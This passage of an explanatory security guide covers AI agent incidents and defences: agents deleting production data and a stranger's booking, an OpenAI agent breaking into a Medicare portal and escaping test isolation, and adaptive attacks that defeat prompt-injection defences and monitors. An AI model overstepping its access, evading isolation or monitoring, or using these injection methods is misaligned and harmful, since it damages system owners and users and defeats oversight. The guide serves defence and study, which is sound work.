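According to the agent's notes, as reported in The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, the booking system refused attempts to book or join a list in someone else's name but did not check who was cancelling. No setting on Andrew's computer could have added that check. He could have blocked the agent from cancelling, but then it could not have cancelled his own classes either.

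The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) said in a notice that Andrew had not explicitly approved the removal. It described the case as an agent achieving the requested task in an unintended way. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the agency advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to have a person review what the agents do.

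### Limiting what an agent can destroy

Development and production need separate passwords as well as separate databases, and the agent should have only the development password. PocketOS had a staging environment, but the agent could access a token that worked in production.

A sandbox can keep such a token out of the agent's reach. Many sandboxes use containers, which give a program its own view of processes, files and network connections (AI Engineer, 2026). If the container includes only the project folder, the agent cannot open a password file elsewhere on the computer. This also limits some accidents with files. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* concerns junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear inside another. Such a link leads nowhere in a container that doesn't include the linked folder. However, containers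 share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the host computer, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program escape.

The sandbox can also restrict network connections to an allow list. Blocking Railway would have stopped the PocketOS agent from deleting the volume, but also from deploying software there. If the agent needs an outside service, the sandbox can add the password to each permitted request without revealing it to the agent, a feature that Cloudflare offers. The agent can still misuse any permitted request. Many sandboxes also save snapshots, but these restore only the sandbox's own files and would not have brought back a database at Railway.

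Narrow credentials limit the damage when the other boundaries fail. A token should ideally specify both the system where it works and the operations it allows. (Later sections cover human approval, rules checked at each tool call and separate identities for agents.)

With delayed deletion, the service disconnects the data at once but erases it only after a waiting period. Deletions through Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay, but the older interface that the agent used erased volumes immediately. Railway has since added the delay to that interface and extended it to backups. Crane wanted a confirmation step that an agent could not complete, such as a text message to the owner. A delay lets automated scripts keep working, but somebody has to notice the deletion before the waiting period ends.

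Delayed deletion usually protects whole volumes or databases. It does not help if an agent overwrites every customer's address in a database that still exists. To undo that, a service can keep a history of changes and restore the database to a chosen moment. Replit's *Data recovery* covers the last 7 or 28 days, depending on the customer's plan.

Backups need separate credentials that the agent never holds. If the agent can delete backups with the token it uses for production data, they offer little protection when that token is misused.

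### One credential, with and without the controls

Suppose a rental software company takes 20 bookings an hour, or 480 a day. Its agent finds a token and at 3 p.m. asks the hosting service to delete the production volume. The company keeps hourly backups on the same volume, and its only other copy is 90 days old. Each later row of the table adds one control to this starting point.

| Arrangement | What the token can destroy | Bookings lost for good |
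|---|---|---|
| Account-wide token, immediate deletion | Production, staging and the hourly backups | 90 × 480 = 43,200 |
| Token limited to staging | The staging database only | None |
| Account-wide token, deletion delayed 48 hours | Nothing at first, although the service goes offline | None if someone cancels in time, otherwise 43,200 |
| Account-wide token, nightly backup under a separate login | Everything except the nightly copy | 15 × 20 = 300 |

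Once the deletion is final, the number of bookings lost is the booking rate multiplied by the age of the newest copy that the token cannot delete. The staging token gives the best result, but only if nobody leaves a stronger token where the agent can find it. If someone does, the separate backup still limits the loss to 300 bookings. It makes sense to use the staging token, the backup and the delay together because each covers a different mistake.

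### What the controls cost

Someone has to set up the second database, the tokens and the backups, but many users of coding agents are not programmers. In *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, a thread on Replit's forum, a user describes trying to create separate databases by hand. The agent deleted the existing database during the attempt. The user recovered it and stopped trying to create separate ones.

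Development also became less convenient after Replit separated the databases. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, another user called the change "a little annoying" during very active development and asked for the old arrangement back. Others suggested connecting the live app to the development database, or having the agent write a script to copy development data into production, but either would restore much of the original danger.

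Replit's documentation lists further drawbacks. Publishing a database change may briefly take the app offline, and the customer pays for the production database's storage and computing. Restoring the database does not restore the app's code, so the user has to match the two by hand.

The agent also can't finish some tasks. For example, it can find a wrong price in the read-only copy of the live data, but a person has to enable editing and correct it. The copy doesn't protect confidentiality either, because the agent can still read every customer record in it. Prisma, which makes database tools for programmers, went further and removed the database reset command in version 8, as Madden (2026) announced in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*. Programmers who used the command to clear a test database now have to do so another way.

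## The Medicare portal breach: an agent that entered someone else's system

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered non-public parts of a website belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's researchers had asked the agent to look into spending on medicine. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026).

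Services Australia could protect itself only through its own server's defences, because it had not chosen to use OpenAI's agent and had no control over the agent's tools or instructions. SaaStr and PocketOS, by contrast, could have given less access to the agents that deleted their data, since they had chosen to use them.

### From entry to disclosure

*Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. The agent first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal for figures about the scheme.

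| Canberra (AEST) | San Francisco (PDT) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | 18 June, 11 a.m.–noon | The agent enters the portal |
| By 12 August | By 11 or 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 9 September, 9.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 10 September, 9.12 p.m. | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
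| 15 September | 14 or 15 September | Services Australia confirms the vulnerability and reports it to the Australian Signals Directorate |
| 22 September | 21 or 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, in New York, makes the breach public |

Some accounts date the breach to 18 June and others to 19 June because of the time difference. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) counts 84 days between the breach and the email, but it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. The gap is 83 days using local dates from either country for both events.

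Counting by Australian dates, 97 days passed between the breach and its public disclosure. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover and record the breach, then at least 29 more to tell Services Australia. The agency took five days to confirm the vulnerability, and the government disclosed the breach nine days later.

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, after another of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed report, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

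### What OpenAI and the government say

OpenAI told Services Australia that the model had not needed an account or password. The model had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server, which it then read back. The company said it had found no evidence that the model reached patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted anything, or kept a way back in. By this account, the breach mainly compromised confidentiality, though the test file also compromised integrity in a minor way.

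The government's first account agreed on the main points. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reports Albanese's statement that the agent tried different techniques to get the information it wanted and reached both public and non-public files. The government had no evidence at that point that the agent had accessed personal information or that the breach extended to the wider Services Australia network, but it was still investigating. Coker adds that the portal holds non-sensitive information. Keeping patient records separate from that information may be the main reason none leaked.

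Albanese said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. Bot Mutiny first reported that an OpenAI model had reached four Australian government systems in June, and later that OpenAI had notified the government about a sixth affected site.

The government set up a taskforce, and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a rapid review with the security agencies and Services Australia. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations but did not release the findings. The full text has since appeared as PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*. PM&C concluded that the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice were "inadequate", although it called the company's later engagement constructive. It also criticised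 the government. Officials had well-tested procedures for malicious attacks, but these were not designed to recognise this kind of incident, so nobody considered its wider implications early on. In PM&C's view, the breach matters less for its direct effects than for what it revealed about the country's preparedness.

### Which sites a research agent may contact

An allow list, the obvious architectural control, might not have stopped the agent, because the statistics portal was a sensible place to look for figures on medical spending and might well have been on a list drawn up for this task. A list of sites does not distinguish a request for a published table from an attempt to reach the files behind it. The approved site would itself have been the target here, whereas in EchoLeak an approved service only passed the data on.

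A stricter design would route all of the agent's web traffic through a program that permits only certain requests, such as fetching pages that a search engine has already indexed. This would block some legitimate research, because statistics portals often generate tables from the choices a visitor makes. For training and testing, developers can instead give the agent a stored copy of part of the web, so that an attack on a copied page does not harm the owner of the real one. However, the copy goes out of date, and tests on it may not show how the model would act on live sites.

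Developers also have to know whether an agent has internet access. The Australian law firm Sparke Helmore describes three incidents that Anthropic reported on 30 July 2026, in which Anthropic's model reached the internet from a partner's test environment and compromised the systems of three organisations. Someone had misunderstood whether the model would be online during the tests.

Controls meant to isolate an agent can fail. In the July incident, OpenAI's models got around the controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* reported that two OpenAI models had compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, though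 the network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the models extra starting access. A sandbox or login page is still worth having, but designers should plan for a capable agent getting past it.

### What happens when a site refuses access

The agent's failed attempt at the Institute of Health and Welfare was an early opportunity to stop it. A harness can pause the task and ask a person after a refusal, instead of just adding the refusal to the context window. Blocking further requests to the Institute's site would not have been enough, because the agent moved on to another organisation's site. The harness would have needed to count refusals over the whole task.

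Such a rule would interrupt a lot of harmless work, because websites turn away automated visitors for many ordinary reasons, such as sending too many requests in a minute or requesting a page reserved for subscribers. Allowing several refusals before stopping would cause fewer interruptions than stopping at the first, but it would also give an agent that keeps trying more attempts.

A better-behaved model would have stopped by itself and reported that some of the data was not public. This is the best argument for model-level defences in this case, since they would have worked on any site, including those no programmer had anticipated. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the model was for internal use only and lacked the safeguards of its public products. The breach is therefore weak evidence about how OpenAI's released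 models behave. But developers run internal tests partly to find out how a new model behaves, so they can hardly rely on its good behaviour to protect other people's systems during those tests.

### Who watches the agent's traffic

Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI, which discovered it only by looking back through its records. Ax Sharma, head of research at the security company Manifold Security, told Coker that if one of the best-resourced AI laboratories cannot detect in real time that its own agent is probing someone else's system, other organisations should assume they can't either without dedicated monitoring.

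Besides keeping records, developers need software that picks out suspicious runs while they are still under way, because there are far too many for people to read. OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions" of training and evaluation runs. Repeated refusals, or requests for a site's internal files, would be reasonable triggers. ASD advises organisations to consider live monitoring, alerts for unauthorised behaviour and ways to interrupt an agent. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Kwon told the parliamentary committee in October that OpenAI had added monitoring that lets staff stop a training run if a model uses the internet improperly.

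Website owners could help monitor agents if they could identify them. Search engines' crawlers usually identify themselves in each request and link to a page with contact details. A research agent's requests could carry the same information, so an agency that noticed something odd in its logs would know whom to contact. The program that forwards the requests should add this information, because a model could leave it out. One disadvantage is that some sites would block the agent once they recognised it.

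### How the affected party finds out

OpenAI sent its notice to a mailbox that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. Albanese called this manner of notification "unacceptable", as Kobie (2026) reports in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*. In OpenAI's defence, security researchers routinely report flaws to such addresses, and the company described what its model had done and offered a briefing. But researchers are usually warning about something that might happen, whereas OpenAI was reporting an intrusion by its own software, almost twelve weeks after the fact. It could be expected to telephone someone and make sure the message had arrived.

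Delays on the Australian side show why this matters. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, so the email waited almost 36 hours. They began validating the report after the weekend and did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, twelve days after the company had offered them. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. But Services Australia could not have shortened the 83 days before the email.

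A developer whose agents use the open web can decide in advance who has the authority to notify the owner of a system that an agent has entered. It can then send a short preliminary warning within days and follow up with details as it learns them. An early warning will sometimes be wrong, and the recipient will waste effort on a false alarm. But waiting for a complete account is also risky, because logs can expire and others can exploit the flaw until it is repaired.

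PM&C recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time, including cases of "misaligned behaviour" that involve no attacker. Kwon said OpenAI would support a mandatory reporting framework. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations do not themselves create a duty or set a start date. The government plans AI safety legislation in 2027, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it also intends to create a regulator. (EU law already sets deadlines for some breach notices, which a later section covers.)

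### Who is legally responsible

Australia's computer offences apply to persons, and an AI agent is not a legal person, so a prosecutor would have to look at the people who ran the agent, or at the company.

Section 478.1 of the Criminal Code covers unauthorised access to restricted data, meaning data protected by an access control system. The prosecution must prove that the accused intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. Section 477.2 covers unauthorised modification of data. Adding data counts as modification under the Code, so the test file could be relevant, but the prosecution must also prove that the accused knew the change was unauthorised and was reckless about impairing data or its security. Sparke Helmore thinks intention could be hard to prove when a model acts on its own or outside its parameters. Evidence held in another country adds to the difficulty.

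On the published facts, the researchers wanted an answer about medical spending and did not intend a break-in. Under the Code, a court can also attribute intention to a company that authorised or permitted an offence, including through a corporate culture that tolerated it. Weak containment alone looks more like carelessness than intention. A company that kept running an agent after learning that it regularly broke into websites would find it harder to deny intention, because under the Code a person intends a result if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events.

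Privacy law is hard to apply to OpenAI. The Privacy Act requires the organisation that holds personal information, in this case Services Australia, to protect it and assess suspected breaches. The Act also allows individuals to sue over serious invasions of privacy, but nobody has an obvious claim if the agent reached no personal information. Sparke Helmore warns that even in a more serious case, a person might be unable to get the evidence to prove that an AI company had been reckless. The firm recommends strong contractual protections with AI suppliers. These help a supplier's customers, but an organisation has no contract to rely on when a stranger's agent visits its website.

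According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), the recommendations include options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which would make intention less important. Australian law already makes a company liable if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official, unless the company can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Under a similar rule for AI agents, a court would ask what limits, monitoring and stopping mechanisms the developer had in place. The rule's effect would depend largely on how the law defined "adequate". A developer could be punished under a demanding standard because reasonable precautions failed against a new kind of behaviour, but if the standard were loose, a written policy that no software enforced might be enough.

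## Twelve defences tested by attackers who knew them

As the Medicare breach suggested, the main advantage of model-level defences is that they can work in situations no programmer foresaw. They therefore suit open-ended work, such as a browser assistant's task of reading unfamiliar pages and acting on them. A company can also adopt them by moving to a newer model or adding a filter, without redesigning anything or changing the agent's tools and permissions.

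### How model-level defences work

Adversarial training adds planted instructions to the examples a model learns from. One example might ask the model to summarise an email that contains a hostile instruction, and give an ordinary summary as the correct output. After many such examples, the model tends to ignore planted instructions. Its developers hope it will also resist kinds of attack that were not in the training data.

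An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in the context window. The system prompt usually comes first, then the user's request, then emails, web pages and other tool results. Developers train the model on conflicts between these sources and reward output that follows the higher-ranked one. A customer who can't retrain the model can write the ranking into the system prompt, but the model might not follow it, as with any other instruction.

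Marking defences, such as Spotlighting in the LLMail-Inject contest, change the text without changing the model. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material, which makes the model less likely to stop following the request.

Injection detectors, such as the classifier that EchoLeak got past, are separate models, often small, trained on a mix of ordinary requests and known attacks. Developers can put a detector in front of almost any agent. Anthropic uses similar "probes" in many of its products to inspect tool results before the main model acts on them.

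### How the attackers adapted

Researchers have often tested such defences by replaying a fixed set of known attacks. In these static tests, the reported attack success rates were near zero for many defences. But a real attacker can study the defence and try something else. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, designed and tuned for each defence. Several of the researchers work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which sell models and have no obvious interest in making model-level defences look weak.

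All their attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes some malicious texts, scores how close each one came to working, keeps the best and uses them to produce the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal numbers to estimate which changes of wording would help. It needs full access to the model, and the researchers still found it unreliable.
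- In reinforcement learning, a second model writes the attacks, and training adjusts that model towards whatever scored well.
- A search attack treats the texts as a breeding population. A language model rewrites the most successful ones, and the weaker ones drop out.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them in an online competition, relied on their own ingenuity.

The table gives the success rate of the automated attacks. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. The other defences are relevant to prompt injection.

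| Defence | How it works | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by origin | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a safety prompt that software has optimised | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against harmful requests | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | Every case tested |
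| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect attacks with a separate model | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Detects attacks with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text disrupts a secret test task | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares tool calls | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

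Attacks succeeded far less often in static tests. Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in material an agent reads during its tasks. On the same benchmark, known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

Many successful attacks looked like legitimate text. Some presented the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this, because the agent still appears to be working on that request. Other attacks resembled routine notes about company policy. A detector could not flag these without also flagging many genuine notes, and the classifier in EchoLeak had the same problem. Attacks on StruQ often imitated the system prompt.

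Attackers succeeded more often against MELON when they knew how it worked. After the agent's normal run, MELON runs the model again, replacing the user's request with a harmless one to summarise the tool results. If the model makes the same tool calls both times, the calls probably came from planted text. An attacker who didn't know about the second run succeeded 76% of the time, because some attacks happened to work only in the normal run. Once the attacker had the paper and the code, the attacker's automated search soon found attacks that told the model to behave innocently when summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

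On a selection of scenarios, the automated search attack succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them, though a scenario counted as broken if any one of hundreds of people broke it.

Nasr and colleagues deliberately favoured the attackers, giving them ample computing power and, for the detectors, the confidence score for each attempt, which a company could keep secret. They tested whether a defence could be broken, but did not measure what resources that would take. They also took the tests for each defence from its original paper, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the defences. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

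All twelve are model-level defences, so the experiment leaves open how well architectural controls withstand the same treatment. (The section on Progent covers adaptive tests of rules that software enforces.)

### The output filter that held

A smaller experiment did include a control in ordinary software. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets, including a login token, in a chatbot's system prompt. An attacking program then sent the chatbot ten prompts per round for up to 500 rounds, rewriting those that came closest to extracting the secrets. The chatbot and the attacking program both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

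Written rules against revealing credentials failed in round 49, tags around the user's text in round 84, an instruction hierarchy in the prompt in round 247, and a version of sandwiching in round 277. Each time, the attacker made little progress for many rounds and then obtained most or all of the secrets at once. Most of these defences still looked strong after 25 rounds.

The output filter was separate code that blocked any answer containing text from the system prompt. It leaked nothing in three runs of 5,000 attacks each, and neither did a combination of all the defences in three more. (The paper gives the total as 15,000 attacks, although six such runs make 30,000.)

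This perfect record is less impressive than it looks because the program that scored the attacks, like the filter, searched for exact matches. If the chatbot had encoded a secret or spelled it out letter by letter, the answer could have passed the filter without being scored as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their company, Swept AI, sells the kind of testing the paper recommends.

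The task was narrow as well. The attacker was the chatbot's own user, and the chatbot had no tools and read no outside documents. The filter was set up in advance with the exact text to look for. An inbox assistant's software has no such fixed text to check for, because almost any sentence in the mailbox might be sensitive and the user may have asked for it. For passwords and access codes, the paper also recommends the simpler remedy of never putting them in the prompt.

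Two other results complicate the paper's conclusion that only software outside the model can enforce security. The first defence to break, in round 39, was partly ordinary software. It checked incoming prompts against fixed patterns, with a detector as a second layer, and had to anticipate every hostile phrasing. Combining all the defences except the output filter also worked much better than using any one of those defences alone. Only 23 of 5,000 attacks on the combination leaked anything, and the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale that gave 0.30 for each secret, so none contained a complete secret word for word.

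The researchers also tested three models with their normal safety settings but no added defence. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 revealed everything within ten rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 300 rounds to reveal all three secrets in one answer. Each model attacked itself, so Claude could have lasted longer partly because it was a weaker attacker or more likely to refuse the task.

### Why repeated attempts matter

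As in the LLMail-Inject contest, an attack that rarely succeeds on a single attempt can become likely to succeed when repeated. The figures Anthropic published for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 are dated, but they show this more clearly than most published results. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with 100. Opus 4.5 still did better than its competitors, some of which reached 92%.

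If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

With *p* = 0.047, this gives 38.2% for ten attempts and 99.2% for 100. The first prediction is close to the measured figure, but the second is far too high, probably because some scenarios are much harder to break than others. If the attacker can never break 37% of the scenarios and has a 7.5% chance per attempt in the remaining 63%, the average for one attempt is still 4.7%, and the predictions for ten and 100 attempts fit well.

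| Attempts | Measured | Same chance in every scenario | 37% of scenarios unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

Other mixtures would fit the three numbers equally well. Some scenarios that resisted 100 attempts might fail on the thousandth, or against a new technique. But the general pattern matters to anyone deploying an agent, because an average over many scenarios does not show whether their agent's task is one of the breakable ones.

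Attackers can also repeat an attack across many targets, and if they don't mind which one they compromise, they need only one attempt to succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing a hidden instruction that is sent to a thousand inboxes and compromises every agent that follows the instruction when summarising the email.

### Results from late 2026

Developers publish such results in system cards, documents that describe the tests they ran on a model. Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes both static and adaptive tests, and their results differ markedly.

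| Test of Fable 5.1 | Type | Without injection safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,804 attacks collected by Gray Swan | Static | 1.0% within 15 attempts | Not tested |
| Browser attacks developed against an older Claude model | Static for this model | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Adaptive | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% |
| Coding, with Gray Swan's stronger attacker | Adaptive | 56.87% of attempts, in 38 of 40 scenarios | 12.80%, in 36 of 40 scenarios |

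Coding is the fairest comparison between the static benchmark and the adaptive attacker. In the benchmark's coding scenarios, attackers succeeded 0.3% of the time within 15 attempts. The adaptive attacker, which had 200 attempts per scenario, succeeded in 38 of its 40 scenarios without the probes and 36 with them.

Even the adaptive result depends on how much work went into the attacker. Gray Swan had trained an earlier version of the attacker on the same 40 scenarios, using older Claude models. Run unchanged against the new model, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts. A later version, trained for longer on more varied attacks, succeeded in 56.87% against the same model.

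The 56.87% figure covers two models, because a safety classifier that screens for dangerous cybersecurity content passes some of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack, so every success in this test came through Opus 4.8. This is encouraging for Fable 5.1, but the classifier chose which requests it received, and the attacks that reached it may have been milder. Customers use both models together, and a safeguard meant to keep the product from helping hackers had made the product itself easier to attack.

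Newer models are usually more resistant to attacks, but progress has been uneven. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, yet 78.6% succeeded within 200 attempts when the model operated a computer through its screen. *The model regressed. The harness shipped*, a commentary on the Opus 4.8 system card, reports that the attack success rate after 100 attempts was 9.6% for Opus 4.8 and 6.0% for its predecessor. Anthropic's later *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

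In the static results in Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts. That was the lowest rate among other developers' models, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison of its own product with its rivals', and the rivals' public versions may have included safeguards that the Claude models lacked in the test.

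OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rarely failed when the attack was in the chat itself but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The higher rate is the relevant one for an agent. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already "saturated" the usual robustness tests, which had become too easy to reveal much. OpenAI therefore trained an automated attacker through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other, and uses it to find weaknesses before release. This brings adaptive attacks into training, which Nasr and colleagues argue is necessary because training on a fixed set of attacks has repeatedly failed. This training will still work best against the kinds of attack that the automated attacker can invent.

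### When a falling rate may be enough

The laboratories argue that a low and falling rate of successful attacks, together with monitoring, can make an agent safe enough for many uses, but they do not promise perfect resistance. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The article's headline reflects optimism after Claude Opus 5 withstood attacks in all 129 browser scenarios.

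Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests overstate the danger. The test attacker trains on the same scenarios it is tested on and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt gives the defenders another chance to notice. An attack also has to get past safeguards at different points, which in Claude Code's auto mode include both the probes and the classifier that reviews tool calls.

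There is some evidence that monitoring repeated attempts helps. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which examines the sequence of a user's queries for signs that they are gradually extracting the system prompt. Two automated attacks recovered much of the prompt from four small models without a defence, but the text they recovered when AdvGuard was in place bore little resemblance to the original. Both attacks adjusted to the model's replies, but an attacker who had studied the monitor and spread his queries over many accounts would be a harder test.

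The argument from detection is also less convincing for indirect injection. An attacker can often buy the same product, practise on his own account and send the victim only the email that worked, so the victim's company sees one attempt. The provider might notice the practice, but nobody will if the attacker can download the agent's model and run it privately.

Whether an attack success rate is low enough depends on how many attacks arrive and how much damage a successful one does. Suppose a company's assistant receives 120 serious attempts a year. At 0.1%, the rate for a single static attempt against Fable 5.1, the company could expect one breach in about eight years. At 12.8%, the adaptive coding result with probes, it could expect about 15 a year. Most companies probably face something between the two, since few attackers are as well prepared as Gray Swan's. Fifteen breaches a year might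 be tolerable for an assistant that suggests restaurants, but one in eight years could be too many for an assistant that can pay invoices.

In Anthropic's browser test with auto mode on, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 110 scenarios with ten attempts each, but the true success rate could still be above zero. When something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 1,100 attempts this gives 0.27%, but the ten attempts in each scenario resemble each other, so it is safer to count the 110 scenarios, which gives 2.7%. Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test, not to new techniques. In the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI similarly says of its alignment tests that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

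A low rate therefore gives a company good reason to expect fewer successful attacks of familiar kinds, as long as it runs the same model and safeguards as in the test. The damage from a successful attack still depends on the access the company has given the agent.

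## The Rule of Two: limiting what one agent may combine

A company that can't rule out a successful injection can still limit what the injection achieves. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out. In Willison's example, a stranger's email asks an assistant to forward the user's password reset messages. The attack fails if the assistant lacks any one of the three capabilities, because it then can't see the reset messages, never reads the stranger's email or can't forward anything.

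Designers can easily overlook a channel through which data can leave. Copilot couldn't send email, but EchoLeak still got data out because a browser loaded an image. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as such a channel, and even a link that the user might click. Users can also assemble the trifecta themselves through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. A single connector for the code-hosting site GitHub supplied all three capabilities, since it could read public issue reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish proposed changes.

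### Meta's wider definition

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) allows an unsupervised agent to have at most two of three properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a booking. A new session starts with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developer needs "another reliable means of validation". Meta modelled the rule partly on one that Google's Chromium browser team adopted in 2019. Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, explains that the team's code should combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

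Meta's second and third properties are broader than Willison's. Suppose an agent reads strangers' messages and can delete a production database, but can't send anything out. It lacks one part of the trifecta but has all three of Meta's properties. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the broader version because his own covered only data theft.

Both definitions are about planted instructions. The agents that deleted data at SaaStr and PocketOS had sensitive access and the power to change state, but no account mentions hostile text, so they could have run unsupervised under the rule. Meta says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that developers still need least privilege.

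### Three versions of a travel agent

If a traveller wants three nights in Lisbon for under €150 a night, an unrestricted agent would read hotel websites, check her calendar and pay with her card. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of instructions to such an agent that a hotel's description might contain: always book this hotel, choose the expensive suite, or copy the user's data into the comments field. A designer who follows the Rule of Two has to remove one of the agent's three properties.

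Meta's travel assistant reads the open web and holds private details, but the user must confirm every reservation or payment. The assistant may open only web addresses that trusted sources have returned. If it could compose addresses itself, it could put the user's passport number in one. It should not open links on a hotel's page either, since the page could offer a different link for each digit and the assistant could reveal the number through the links it opens. The assistant can still give bad advice, because hidden text may push one hotel to the top of its list. The user might also approve a sensible hotel without noticing their passport number in the comments field.

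Another version browses and fills in forms, but has no saved logins, card or calendar. OpenAI's Atlas browser offers a similar "logged out mode", which Willison called "very smart". This agent can send enquiries and request free holds, but it cannot pay. Hostile text could still make it reserve rooms at ten hotels in the traveller's name, and a hotel might learn her maximum price if she included it in her request. The agent could also harm a website's owner. Meta lists a web research assistant with these two properties as an acceptable design, but the agent that entered the Medicare portal was doing similar work.

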